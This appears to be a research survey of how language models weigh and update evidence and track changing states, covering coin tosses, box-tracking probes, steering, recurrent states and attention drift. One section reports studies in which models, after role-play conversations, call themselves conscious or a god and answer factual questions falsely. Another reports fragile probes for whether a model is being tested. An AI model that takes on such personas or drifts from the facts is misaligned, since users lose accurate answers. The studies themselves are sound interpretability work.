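| Model | 100 tosses: record | 100 tosses: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
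| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 8.7 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models treated 64 earlier tosses as if there had been 20 to 53 when the tosses were shown as a record, and 9 to 151 when they were summarised. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. On the next-toss question, the three largest models gave records and summaries about equal weight, but too little. When the proportion in the new tosses changed, their predictions moved by 0.32 to 0.38 of that change, whereas an ideal observer's would move by 0.20.

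In a simpler comparison that doesn't need the regression, the researchers took records and summaries of 64 tosses that led a model to estimates within 0.02 of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four of the six smaller models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. Only Qwen3-32B responded the same way to both.

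The layout of the text also mattered. When the 16 new tosses were on their own line, Llama-3.1-8B's continuation shifted by 0.36 times any change in their proportion of heads. The continuation did not respond to the new tosses when they were on the same line as the old record.

A model can have a high evidence weight without holding a belief firmly. On the 100-toss question, Qwen3-235B repeated the summary's original proportion in 74 per cent of its answers after new tosses, and used the new tosses in various ways in the rest. Its evidence weight of 100 therefore averages answers that ignored the new tosses with answers that used them, and may not describe any single answer well.

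### Beliefs set by steering

Steering can give a model the right prediction without the resistance to change that should go with it. Li and colleagues computed the average difference between a model's activations after records with 75 per cent heads and those with 25 per cent. They added this vector once, at the last few positions of a record of 16 tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector changed the prediction by about as much as a real difference in the records would.

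After 16 new tosses, at most 12 per cent of the steered difference remained, compared with 42 per cent of the difference between real records. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were at most 24 per cent and 43 per cent. The steered difference survived when the researchers replaced the new tosses with a passage of the same length about a town library, so the new evidence caused the loss.

Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently, keeping 34 to 61 per cent of the steered difference and 29 per cent of the natural one. Three quarters of its layers use a recurrent state instead of ordinary attention, which might help a change persist. But it is also newer and larger than the other two models, so comparing the three can't isolate the cause. The remaining models had no usable continuation for the test.

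The researchers also tried to make the model give a short record as much weight as a long one by changing its activations directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, they added the average difference in activations between long and short records to those of a short record. The short record still counted as only 3 to 5 tosses, while the long one counted as 17. Transplanting activations from the end of a long record didn't work either.

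Li and colleagues propose that the models don't keep a count of the evidence but recover it from the text each time they answer. This would explain why steering is fragile, since the text contains no tosses that support the steered prediction. It also fits Tang and colleagues' finding that models gather the facts about a box only after a question about it. Li and colleagues also blocked Llama-3.1-8B's access to the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record. The record's effect on the prediction fell to 34 per cent of its earlier size, and its evidence weight fell to 29 per cent. The activations for the last 16 tosses could still contain information about the first 48, but this wasn't enough to replace the tosses themselves.

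### Writing out the counts first

The errors almost disappeared when models reasoned in writing before they answered. In three models, 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses, whether the model had seen a record or a summary. The models usually wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total.

The written count then determined the answer, even when the count was wrong. In Qwen3.8-27B, a miscount implied a different answer from the true count in 183 cases, and the model followed the miscount in 179 of them. Reasoning was also slow, taking a median of 1,926 to 11,149 tokens, depending on the model, for a record of 64 tosses after new evidence.

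Some newer commercial models came close to the ideal without long reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 4 Argon treated 64 tosses as 58 to 64, whether it was given records or summaries. Claude Opus 5.5 treated them as 66, but it did some reasoning first on 98 per cent of the prompts. GPT-6 Sol still treated the two forms differently, giving records a weight of 67 to 72 tosses and summaries only 39 to 49.

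### Following predictions one toss at a time

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 100 coin flips. After each flip, it compared the model's probability of heads with the ideal prediction. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

The second result is harder to interpret because the models had to predict the next flip by choosing one of two letters. If a coin lands heads three times out of four, the best single guess is heads every time. A model that puts nearly all its probability on the letter for heads may be making that guess, even if its estimate of the chance of heads is much lower. Li and colleagues' questions about 100 tosses avoid this problem.

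BayesBench also tests whether it matters how the evidence arrives. In the single-turn version, one message lists all the flips so far. In the multi-turn version, each flip arrives in its own message. Both versions end with the total number of heads and tails, so a model that relied on the totals would give the same prediction in both. The larger models nearly did, but the smaller ones sometimes gave visibly different predictions. Qwen 2.5 3B had the largest gap, so the researchers varied the number of flips per message:

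| Flips per message | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 26.4 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 21.5 | 18.2 |

One flip per message was the worst format, but a single long message was not the best, so the error depends on how the flips are grouped and not just on whether the conversation has several turns. The text included the counts throughout, so having them there is not enough to prevent the error. The models that Li and colleagues studied also used the counts in a calculation.

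In another task, the models were given 50 ratings by one user, then estimated which of four types the user belonged to and predicted how the user would rate another item. Samanta and colleagues measured the distance between the models' probabilities and the ideal ones on a scale from 0 to 100. For the user's type, the distance was 61.4 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 45.4 for the 70-billion-parameter one. For the predicted rating, it was 28.1 for the smaller model and 53.0 for the larger. The larger model was therefore better at working out the type but worse at predicting the rating. It looks as if the larger model updated its state but did not use it properly. Some distance is to be expected because the ideal probabilities were based on more detailed information about each type than the models had, but that alone doesn't explain why the larger model did worse on the ratings.

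### When the correct update is unclear

Researchers can calculate the correct update in these tests because they chose the rules. The taxi test requires a complete street map, and the coin test requires a coin whose probability of heads never changes. Samanta and colleagues also tested models on social conflicts and medical symptoms, but could not calculate an ideal sequence of predictions for either.

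The right evidence weight also depends on whether the world can change. If a coin has a fixed chance of heads, 64 old tosses should outweigh 16 new ones. But if 64 people saw the oranges in the garage last week and one person has just seen them in the kitchen, the new report should usually count for more. A model that generally favours recent evidence would do badly in the first case and well in the second. Li and colleagues told their models that the coin's probability was fixed, so a low evidence weight was an error in their test, though it might not be in a conversation about where things are.

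Even for a fixed coin, a reported probability has no single correct weight, because the right weight depends on how much to trust the source. Models that reasoned about such a report used different rules. After new tosses, Qwen3.8-27B ignored the report in 54 per cent of its answers, while Qwen3-32B most often calculated how likely the source was to be right.

The measured weight depends on the question and can also depend on where the question appears. Llama-3.1-8B did not revise a reported probability after 16 new tosses when asked about the next 100 tosses, but it treated the same report as worth 54 tosses when asked about the next toss. Qwen3-32B treated a record of 64 tosses as worth 53 when the next-toss question opened the model's own reply, and as worth 30 when the question came at the end of the user's message. Comparisons between models therefore need to use the same question in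 the same format.

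## Reading the state with probes before and after a change

The coin experiments suggested that models recover the count of the evidence from the text each time they answer, instead of keeping a running count. If models treat facts about the world the same way, a model that reads about Noah's move won't work out where the oranges are until it is asked. Researchers can test this by applying probes right after the sentence about the move, before any question.

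### Beakers and text adventures

Early probes seemed to show that language models keep a running record of the situation a text describes. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied two early transformers, BART and T5, using texts about two small worlds. In Alchemy, a text lists the coloured liquids in seven beakers and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. TextWorld generates text adventure games in which a player might open a chest and take a key. The researchers fine-tuned each model to continue such texts, froze its parameters and trained a linear probe to pick out the true statements about the current situation, such as "the second beaker has 2 red".

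Unlike most current models, BART and T5 have an encoder, which takes in the whole text at once and lets every position attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. An instruction that empties the second beaker can therefore change the activations at "the second beaker" in the opening description. In Alchemy, Li and colleagues looked for each beaker's current contents in the activations at its mention in that description. In a model that processes text only from left to right, these activations could not reflect the instruction, because it comes later.

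The figures are percentages of correct results. A complete state counts as correct only if every beaker or object in it is correct.

| | Alchemy: single beakers | Alchemy: complete states | TextWorld: single objects or pairs | TextWorld: complete states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
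| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

The update equation requires the complete state, which the main probe recovered at best 53.8 per cent of the time. Using only the last mention of each object raised this to 58.6 per cent. In Alchemy, the probe recovered the complete state 14.3 per cent of the time, about what we would expect if its errors on the seven beakers were independent (0.755^7 ≈ 0.14).

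Li and colleagues also edited the activations. They wrote two texts with the same opening description, one ending with an instruction that empties beaker 1 and the other with an instruction that empties beaker 2. They then took the activations for the first text and replaced the ones at the description of beaker 2 with those from the second text. The mixture should represent both beakers as empty, although no real text produced it. With the mixed activations, T5 generated next instructions that made sense with both beakers empty 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the two unmixed sets. For BART, the figures were 57.7, 20.4 and 16.1 per cent.

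The activations at a beaker's description therefore affect what the model writes next. But the experiment involved only emptied beakers, so it doesn't show what the activations contain after someone pours one liquid into another. Li and colleagues also left open whether the models' mistakes come from mistakes in these representations.

### A task that requires real changes

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalysed the Alchemy results and found that most of the cases were easy. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7 per cent of the beaker states were the same as at the start. Another 24.9 per cent were beakers that had become empty, and an instruction like "drain the fourth beaker" gives that result whatever the beaker held before. The probe was right in 86.8 per cent of these cases but in only 3.1 per cent of the rest.

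This reanalysis still leaves some evidence of updating. Even if the probe got every unchanged beaker right, it must also have got more than half of the emptied ones right to reach 86.8 per cent. The activations at the emptied beakers' descriptions therefore reflected the later instruction. But the probe could hardly ever find a result that depends on both the old contents and the change, such as what a beaker holds after someone adds liquid to it.

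Kim and Schuster designed the box task to require such results. Seven boxes hold up to three objects each, and up to 12 operations add, remove or move objects. For example, Box 0 might start with an apple and Box 1 with a peach. Someone puts a watch into Box 1, then moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should name the peach, the watch and the apple.

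No operation empties a box outright, so no single sentence gives the contents of a box that has changed. The objects are ordinary things that could be in any box, because a model might otherwise guess from its training data that, for example, eggs are in a bowl. Kim and Schuster also made versions in which the worked examples and the test share almost no words, and they kept similar starting arrangements of objects from appearing in both the training and test data.

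They reported accuracy separately for boxes whose contents had changed and boxes whose contents had not. Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description, so it did well on unchanged boxes and scored close to zero on changed ones. A single average would have hidden this difference. One version of GPT-3.5 still named the exact contents more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the same box. The GPT-3.5 models had been trained on much more computer code, which may explain their better results. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) investigated that explanation with open models, such as Llama 2 and DeepSeek.

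### Assembling the answer at the question

A model that answers box questions correctly might keep a record of every box or work out one box on request. Tang and colleagues tested this in CodeLlama-13B and two other models. They took the activations at the last word before the answer, which is "the" in "Box 1 contains the", and trained three sets of linear probes, with one probe per object in each set:

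- Global probes identify which of the seven boxes an object is in, or that it is in none of them.
- Local probes determine only whether an object is in the box that the question is about.
- Mention probes determine whether the text has mentioned an object at all.

Most of the 100 possible objects don't appear in any given text, so a probe could score well by always predicting "absent". Tang and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on only the objects the text mentions. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 0.3 on these objects, while the local probes reached nearly 0.9. Guessing would give about 0.12 for the global probes, which have eight possible answers, and 0.5 for the local ones, which have two. The last word therefore carries a little information about where everything is, but not enough to locate most objects outside the box in question.

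The model might keep its record somewhere else. Tang and colleagues also probed the other words in the question and the full stop after the last operation, but "the" gave the best results. They could not recover the new contents of the affected boxes from the sentence describing each operation either. The model could still have a record in a form that linear probes can't read.

After the question arrives, the earlier and final contents of the box become readable at around the same layers, which suggests that the model combines the relevant operations all at once. If it went through them in order, probes for the earlier contents should work best in earlier layers. The small transformers that learned to compose swaps did combine them layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because the text names every object, so the model can pick out the right names without following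 the steps.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion with four Gemma and Llama models. Their texts put one object in each of three boxes and then swap the contents of two boxes. If a model rearranged its record straight after the swap, patching in activations from another text at the full stop of the swap sentence should transfer that text's arrangement for all three boxes. The patch mainly affected one box. Patching at the colon just before the answer had a strong effect whichever box the question was about.

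The weak effect at the full stop is better evidence than the strong effect at the colon, which is unsurprising because almost everything that determines the answer has to pass through that position. Oh and Demberg also found that the object's name comes directly from its first mention in the text, and that the swap changes which mention the model looks up. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention steps, were enough for 89 per cent accuracy on the task. These results cover only one swap, or two in a follow-up, and objects with single-token names.

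Transformers sometimes compute the current state before they are asked about it. At the end of each route, a probe could read the current intersection from the best taxi model's internal state. This is probably because every next turn depends on where the taxi is, so training rewards the model for keeping that location available. Ordinary text probably rewards such tracking less, since the next sentence rarely depends on the contents of all seven boxes.

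In the example of Noah's oranges, a probe at the end of the sentence about the move may therefore find nothing, even in a model that will answer correctly. A fairer test adds the same question to both versions of the text, with and without the move, and applies the probe just before the answer. The probe then measures only the state that the model assembles for that question, so the researcher has to repeat the test with a question about the hammer to find out whether the rest of the state stayed the same.

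### A tag that removes an object everywhere

Tang and colleagues found that the model treats adding an object to a box much like an initial description of the object being there, but treats removing one differently. They measured how highly the model ranked an object as the next word, with and without a sentence about someone removing it. The sentence lowered the object's rank relative to other objects, as it should, but it did so even when the object was removed from a different box than the one in the question. Tang and colleagues suspected that the model marks the object itself as removed, without regard to the box.

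They trained further probes to classify each combination of object and box as absent, present or removed. For a sentence like "Remove the jar from Box 2", they could read this information at both "jar" and "2". To find out which of the two the model uses, they erased the information from one place at a time in 100 texts that the model had originally completed correctly. They did this by deleting the part of the activations that lies along the directions a linear probe responds to, then letting the model continue.

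Erasing the signal at "jar" in an early layer made the model name the jar as if nobody had removed it, but erasing the signal at "2" did not. So the model relies on a crude "remove tag" attached to the jar, even though the activations at the box number contain the more useful fact that the jar has left Box 2 in particular. The signal at the box number also faded as more operations followed, while the one at the object stayed fairly stable.

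The tag gives the right answer in the original box task because each object exists only once, so once the jar has left Box 2, it isn't in any other box unless someone puts it there. Tang and colleagues worked out three situations in which the tag should cause errors and wrote 300 texts for each. In the table, "omitted" is the percentage of texts in which the model wrongly left out the object, and "restored" is the percentage of those errors corrected by erasing the tag in the best single layer.

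| Text | Correct answer includes | Omitted, CodeLlama-13B | Omitted, Llama-3.1-70B | Restored, 13B | Restored, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Someone removes the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | hat | 84 | 49 | 66 | 59 |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Someone removes the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | pill | 56 | 27 | 73 | 74 |
| The peach is in Box 1. Someone removes it and puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | peach | 62 | 1 | 24 | 50 |

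The texts about the hat have the highest error rates but are the weakest evidence. They describe removing a hat from a box that doesn't contain one, so a reader might reasonably assume that the writer meant Box 3. The texts with two pills don't have this problem, so a model that drops the pill from Box 3 has over-updated.

The tag can't be the whole mechanism. Llama-3.1-70B almost always named the peach after someone put it back, so it must take account of the later sentence somehow. Its 50 per cent repair rate comes from only a handful of errors. In CodeLlama-13B, erasing the tag restored the peach in only 24 per cent of cases. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the model also having to get the order of events right, and erasing a tag doesn't affect that.

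The original box task contains none of these situations, so it would have missed the errors. The researchers found them by working out how the model removes an object and then writing texts in which that method fails.

### Models that carry a state forward

Some architectures can't leave all the work until the question. In outline, the recurrent state of a state-space model such as Mamba after token t is

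s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t x_t,

where x_t is the current input, A_t controls how much of each part of the old state survives, and B_t controls what the input adds. To replace "garage" with "kitchen", such a model has to shrink one part of its state and add to another. A pure Mamba model also can't look back at the original sentence if it gets this wrong.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, compared what they could recover from the recurrent state and from the residual stream in several Mamba models. They used a lens, a fixed mapping from activations to the words that those activations make more likely in the model's later output. Unlike a probe, a lens needs no labelled examples. In one prompt, the model has to work out what borders the state where the Space Needle is. In one layer of Mamba-2, the lens's top word for the recurrent state was "Seattle"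 from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. For the residual stream, "Seattle" fell out of the top 100 words in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", and came back at the end.

The pattern doesn't always hold. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" became readable late in the residual stream but never reached the top 100 in the recurrent state. Lists of 80 words gave more systematic results. Towards the end of a list, an average of 7.5 earlier words were among the lens's top five words in at least one layer of Mamba-1's recurrent state. The average was 6.7 for Mamba-2's recurrent state and 2.1 for the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer of similar size. This isn't a fair comparison of total memory, because a transformer can also attend to the earlier positions.

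These experiments test whether information persists, but they never replace one fact with another. Persistence is useful for the hammer, which stays where it was, but harmful for the oranges, which are moved, if the old room remains as prominent as the new one. A test of malleability would have to probe the recurrent state for both rooms before and after the move.

Haq (2026), in *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models*, added a running state of 64 numbers to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, without changing GPT-2's own parameters. The system reads clues about a secret number, such as "The codeword is even", one at a time and updates the state after each. When the question comes, the clues are no longer in GPT-2's context, so they can affect its answer only through the state. Haq compared this system with a fine-tuned GPT-2 that had all the clues in its context. The figures are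 percentages of correct answers.

| Possible numbers | Clues | 64-number state | All clues in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 97.2 | 96.4 |
| 16 | 4 | 92.0 | 96.4 |
| 16 | 8 | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 91.2 | 95.2 |
| 32 | 8 | 73.4 | 94.2 |

With 16 possible numbers, the system was about as accurate after 16 clues as after four. Its accuracy fell when it had more possibilities to tell apart, which reflects a limit on expressiveness. Resetting the state after the first clue cut accuracy to between 35 and 44 per cent, so the state carries early evidence through the later updates.

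Haq also tracked the system's probabilities from clue to clue. A perfect system would put all its probability on numbers that fit the clues so far. With eight possible numbers, the share of probability on those numbers was 1.00 after the first clue and 0.97 after the last. With 32, it fell from 0.96 to 0.73. Haq describes this as probability leaking back onto eliminated numbers at each update. For example, one clue might rule out 19, and a later clue about something else might make the system assign probability to 19 again.

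Part of the fall could have another cause, because each clue also eliminates new numbers. A system might lower the probability of a newly eliminated number too little, which is under-updating, or raise the probability of a number it had already ruled out, even though that probability should not have changed. The total combines these two errors, but tracking each number after its elimination would separate them.

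The state also lost clues when a sequence was longer than those in training. Haq trained models on three clues and a question, and their accuracy fell from 82 to 62 per cent when the sequence grew from four turns to eight and the answer still depended on the first clue. With all the clues in context, accuracy fell only from 89 to 84 per cent. All the clues were true and none replaced another, so Haq's main experiments test whether the state accumulates evidence but not whether it corrects it.

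### Probes that do the work themselves

A powerful probe can also mislead by working out the answer itself, for example by finding the last room named after "oranges".

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model or the probe's own ability to memorise. If the real task is to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, the control task gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 97 per cent on the real task and 95 per cent on the control would have a selectivity of only two points, so its 97 per cent would be poor evidence about the model. On labelling parts of speech, Hewitt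 and Liang found linear probes more selective than multilayer ones with similar accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. Control tasks also assume that the activations don't help predict the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise.

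For tracking facts, the most likely shortcut is to report the last room named, and a control that gives words random labels would also miss it. A more suitable control comes from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which uses probes to predict whether patching an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison did better than their shuffled versions, so they detected more than position.

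A researcher could do the same with the oranges by shuffling the labels among stories that name the same room last. If a probe trained on the real labels does no better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it has probably learned only to report the last room named. The stories need to include some in which the oranges are not in the last room named, such as one that ends with Noah taking the milk to the garage.

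Li and colleagues ran a related check in TextWorld by probing for one object's state at mentions of a different, randomly chosen object. For T5, the share of complete states that the probe recovered fell only from 53.8 to 50.4 per cent. Much of the information the probe found was therefore available throughout the text and not specific to the object being probed.

### Probes that stop fitting

The opposite problem arises when the activations contain the right fact in a form that the probe doesn't detect. A linear probe measures how far an activation lies along one direction in activation space, and that direction can depend on the texts the researcher used to find it.

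In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured this for directions that are supposed to indicate whether a model is being tested. Noël built 36 directions per model by varying the wording around the same tasks. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two directions from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. Changing the wording could even reverse the correlation between model size and the probe's score, which was +0.94 with one wording and −0.82 with another across the same four Qwen models.

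Stories in which the oranges move to another room are worded differently from stories in which they stay put, so a probe for which room they are in needs training stories of both kinds. To check whether the wording matters, a researcher can train one probe on each kind of story and test each probe on both kinds. If each probe works only on the kind it was trained on, the model represents the room in two forms. If neither probe works even on its own kind, the information is probably absent or in a form that linear probes can't read.

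Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a probe can stop fitting partway through a single conversation. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They added "Yes" or "No" to each question and trained a linear probe on the activations at that word to distinguish true answers from false ones. They then summarised the probe's results on a set of questions as a margin:

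margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)],

where φ is the probe's score and a higher score means "more factual". If the probe gives a true answer 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. A negative total means that the probe now scores false answers as more factual than true ones.

The first attempt failed when a user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of each real answer. The margin became negative within a few turns. The probe might have been detecting the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day conversations to the probe's training data, with the true answers still labelled as true, to find a direction that would track the facts regardless of the instructions.

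This improved direction also flipped when the model read the script of a conversation in which an AI comes to describe itself as conscious, and another in which an AI endorses the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both, the margin for questions about the topic became negative, while the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same. The percentage of questions the model itself answered correctly followed a similar pattern, with "no" counted as correct for questions such as whether the model has conscious experiences.

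| Questions | Without a conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0.0 |

Gemma had not written either script, but the result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. The flip was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and hardly appeared in the 4-billion one. In Qwen3 14B, the researchers could reproduce only the opposite-day result, because the model did poorly on the other questions even without a conversation.

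Several variations help to identify the cause:

- In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was.
- After a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the margin barely changed. It moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious, but still much less than after the conversations.
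- After the chakras conversation, the researchers added a turn in which the user reveals that it was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on the topic recovered much of the way but did not become positive again.

Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations. They also took the activations after the answer word, so they could not directly test whether this direction influences the answer.

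### Changed belief, changed code or changed role

The flip could mean that the conversation changed what the model represents as true, much as testimony might change a person's belief. It could also mean that the model still has its information about the topic but the direction no longer tracks it. The model might have started to encode the same fact differently, or the activations might now reflect what the character it is playing would say.

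Training a new probe after the conversation would not show whether the model had reversed its belief or the code it uses to represent that belief. With only two possible answers, a linear probe cannot distinguish these cases. If the researcher labels the true answers as true, the new probe will learn the reversed direction and score well in both.

The model's answers are more useful, because if only the code had changed, the model should have kept answering correctly while the old probe failed. Instead, its accuracy on chakras fell from 77.8 per cent to zero, so a change of code can't be the whole explanation, though it may be part of it. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues steered the model along a direction that normally makes it answer "yes" more often. The same steering made it answer "no" more often after the chakras conversation, but had its usual effect after the consciousness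 conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model is playing a role. The scripted argument supports this, because the margin changed with each speaker and not just when new evidence appeared. The stories also fit, since they contain similar claims but don't present the model as having made them. The incomplete recovery after the criticism fits less well, although one turn may not be enough to end a role built up over the rest of the conversation.

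A stronger test would use a task that depends on the fact but lies outside the role. After the chakras conversation, a researcher could ask the model to correct the errors in a passage from a physiology textbook. If the model corrects the false claims, it still has the correct information and can use it. If it leaves them in, its belief is more likely to have changed, though it could also still be playing the role.

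If a character in a story, Ann, says that the oranges are in the garage after Noah has moved them to the kitchen, a probe might detect either where they are or where Ann says they are. To tell which, researchers must train the probe on stories in which some characters are mistaken, then test it on new stories in which the speaker changes but the oranges stay in the same place.

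## Interventions that test whether the model uses the updated state

To test whether a model relies on the information a probe reads, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the answer. Guo and colleagues did this for old-value errors, using a benchmark they call Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM). They first examined the model's answers, then looked for the cause of the errors in its attention, and finally tried to repair the errors.

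### Errors that return an old value

In their simplest test, the model must give the latest of several values of one variable, and unrelated lines pad the text to a fixed length. Qwen2.5-7B was almost always right when the variable's value had never changed. In 20-line texts, its accuracy was 91 per cent with two old values and 51 per cent with eight. In 80-line texts, the figures were 70 and 38 per cent.

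Of the model's 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable, and the other two were copied from elsewhere in the text. The model had therefore found the right variable nearly every time. But it might have missed the last assignment altogether, since a model that skipped that line would also return an old value.

The answer format can hide a model's use of old preferences. On ICF-Bench, another benchmark with changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69 per cent when it wrote its own answers and 71 per cent on multiple choice. It followed an old preference in 82 per cent of its wrong written answers, but in only 29 per cent of its wrong multiple-choice answers.

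Newer models can handle many more old values. With 256 old values, GPT-4o returned one of them on 32 of 36 questions, even after a sentence of reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason at greater length, got all 36 right.

### Reading a finished state and working one out

Guo and colleagues gave the strongest models a harder task. In a warehouse log, 16 slots each hold a parcel, and each operation moves the contents of two, three or four slots in a cycle. The model has to ignore operations that are cancelled or only simulated. After 2,048 operations, it has to name the parcel in one slot. It can reason in writing but can't run code.

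GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 such questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and 13 wrongly, and ran out of space on the other nine. When the researchers replaced the log with a snapshot, a list of what every slot contains at the end, both models answered all 40 questions correctly.

Given the snapshot, a model only has to understand the question, find the slot and report its contents. Failing this test would show a problem unrelated to change. Both models passed, so their errors on the logs must come from working out the final state, not from reading it.

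The snapshot is also much shorter than the log, so length could still explain the model's errors. The researchers tested this on four pilot logs that GPT-5.6 Sol had got wrong. It got all four right when they marked every operation as cancelled, which kept the text the same length, and again when they cancelled only the operations that didn't affect the answer. The model therefore seems to struggle to pick out the relevant operations, although four logs are very few.

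All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named a parcel that had been in the slot earlier. With 16 parcels and hundreds of moves, nearly every parcel has been in nearly every slot, so almost any wrong answer would look like an old-value error. In one example, Opus correctly traced a slot's contents back through 210 moves and then misread a cycle. This is a slip in a long calculation and may have little in common with Qwen's preference for outdated values.

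### Where the attention goes

To look inside smaller models, Guo and colleagues wrote 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about music, meals or ways of learning, such as from learning visually to reading. They trained a linear probe on the final-layer activations at the point where the answer begins. When the models answered with an old preference, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave the current preference 3.2 to 6.4 per cent.

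The current value was therefore readable when the models answered incorrectly. But some of these answers may not be errors. In half of the dialogues, the user later mentions "still thinking about" the old choice while comparing options, which a reader could take to mean that the user had switched back to it. The published counts imply that 507 of Qwen's 589 old-value answers came from those dialogues. When the researchers reworded the remark to say the old choice was no longer current, old-value answers in those dialogues fell from 85 to 26 per cent. The probe results come from the original wording, so part of the gap between probe and answer could come from ambiguity about what the user meant.

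The ambiguity doesn't fully explain why Qwen gives the old value. In another comparison, every dialogue described the old choice as outdated, and only the position of that remark varied. Qwen gave the old value 15 per cent of the time when the remark was far from the question and 37 per cent when it was close.

The researchers next measured how the models divided their attention. If A_old is the total attention on old values at the answer position and A_current is the attention on the current one, the old-value share is

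ρ = A_old / (A_old + A_current).

For example, if the old values receive 30 per cent of all attention and the current value receives 10 per cent, the share is 0.75. After adjusting for text length, Qwen's share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model answered with an old value than when it answered correctly. Guo and colleagues call this shift towards old values attention drift. In Llama the difference was only 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. In five models, conflicting updates drew attention towards old values even when the answer was correct, so a model can show some drift and still update correctly.

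### Replacing parts of a failed run

A link between attention and errors does not show that one causes the other, so the researchers replaced parts of the computation. To assign attention, the model compares a vector at the current position, the query, with a vector at each earlier position, the key. The better the match, the more attention the earlier position receives.

They took 120 texts from the simple task that Qwen had got wrong and renamed the variable in the earlier assignments. The same values then appeared in the same places but no longer belonged to the variable in the question, and Qwen answered correctly. They copied one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one and measured

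R = 100 × (g_replaced − g_failed) / (g_successful − g_failed),

where g is the model's score for the current value minus its score for the old one. If g is −2 in the failed run, 3 in the successful run and 2 after the replacement, R is 80, so the replacement restores 80 per cent of the difference.

| Component replaced in Qwen2.5-7B | Average recovery, per cent |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, early and middle layers | −0.5 |
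| Residual stream, late layers | 78.1 |
| Keys of the old values | 49.2 |
| Key of the current value | −21.3 |
| Query at the last position | 11.2 |

The keys of the old values matter more than any other part of attention, which fits the idea that old values compete with the current one. However, the design partly guarantees this result, because the replacement keys come from lines about a different variable. The experiment shows that the model chooses between assignments by matching them to the question, but it doesn't explain why the model fails to prefer the latest assignment.

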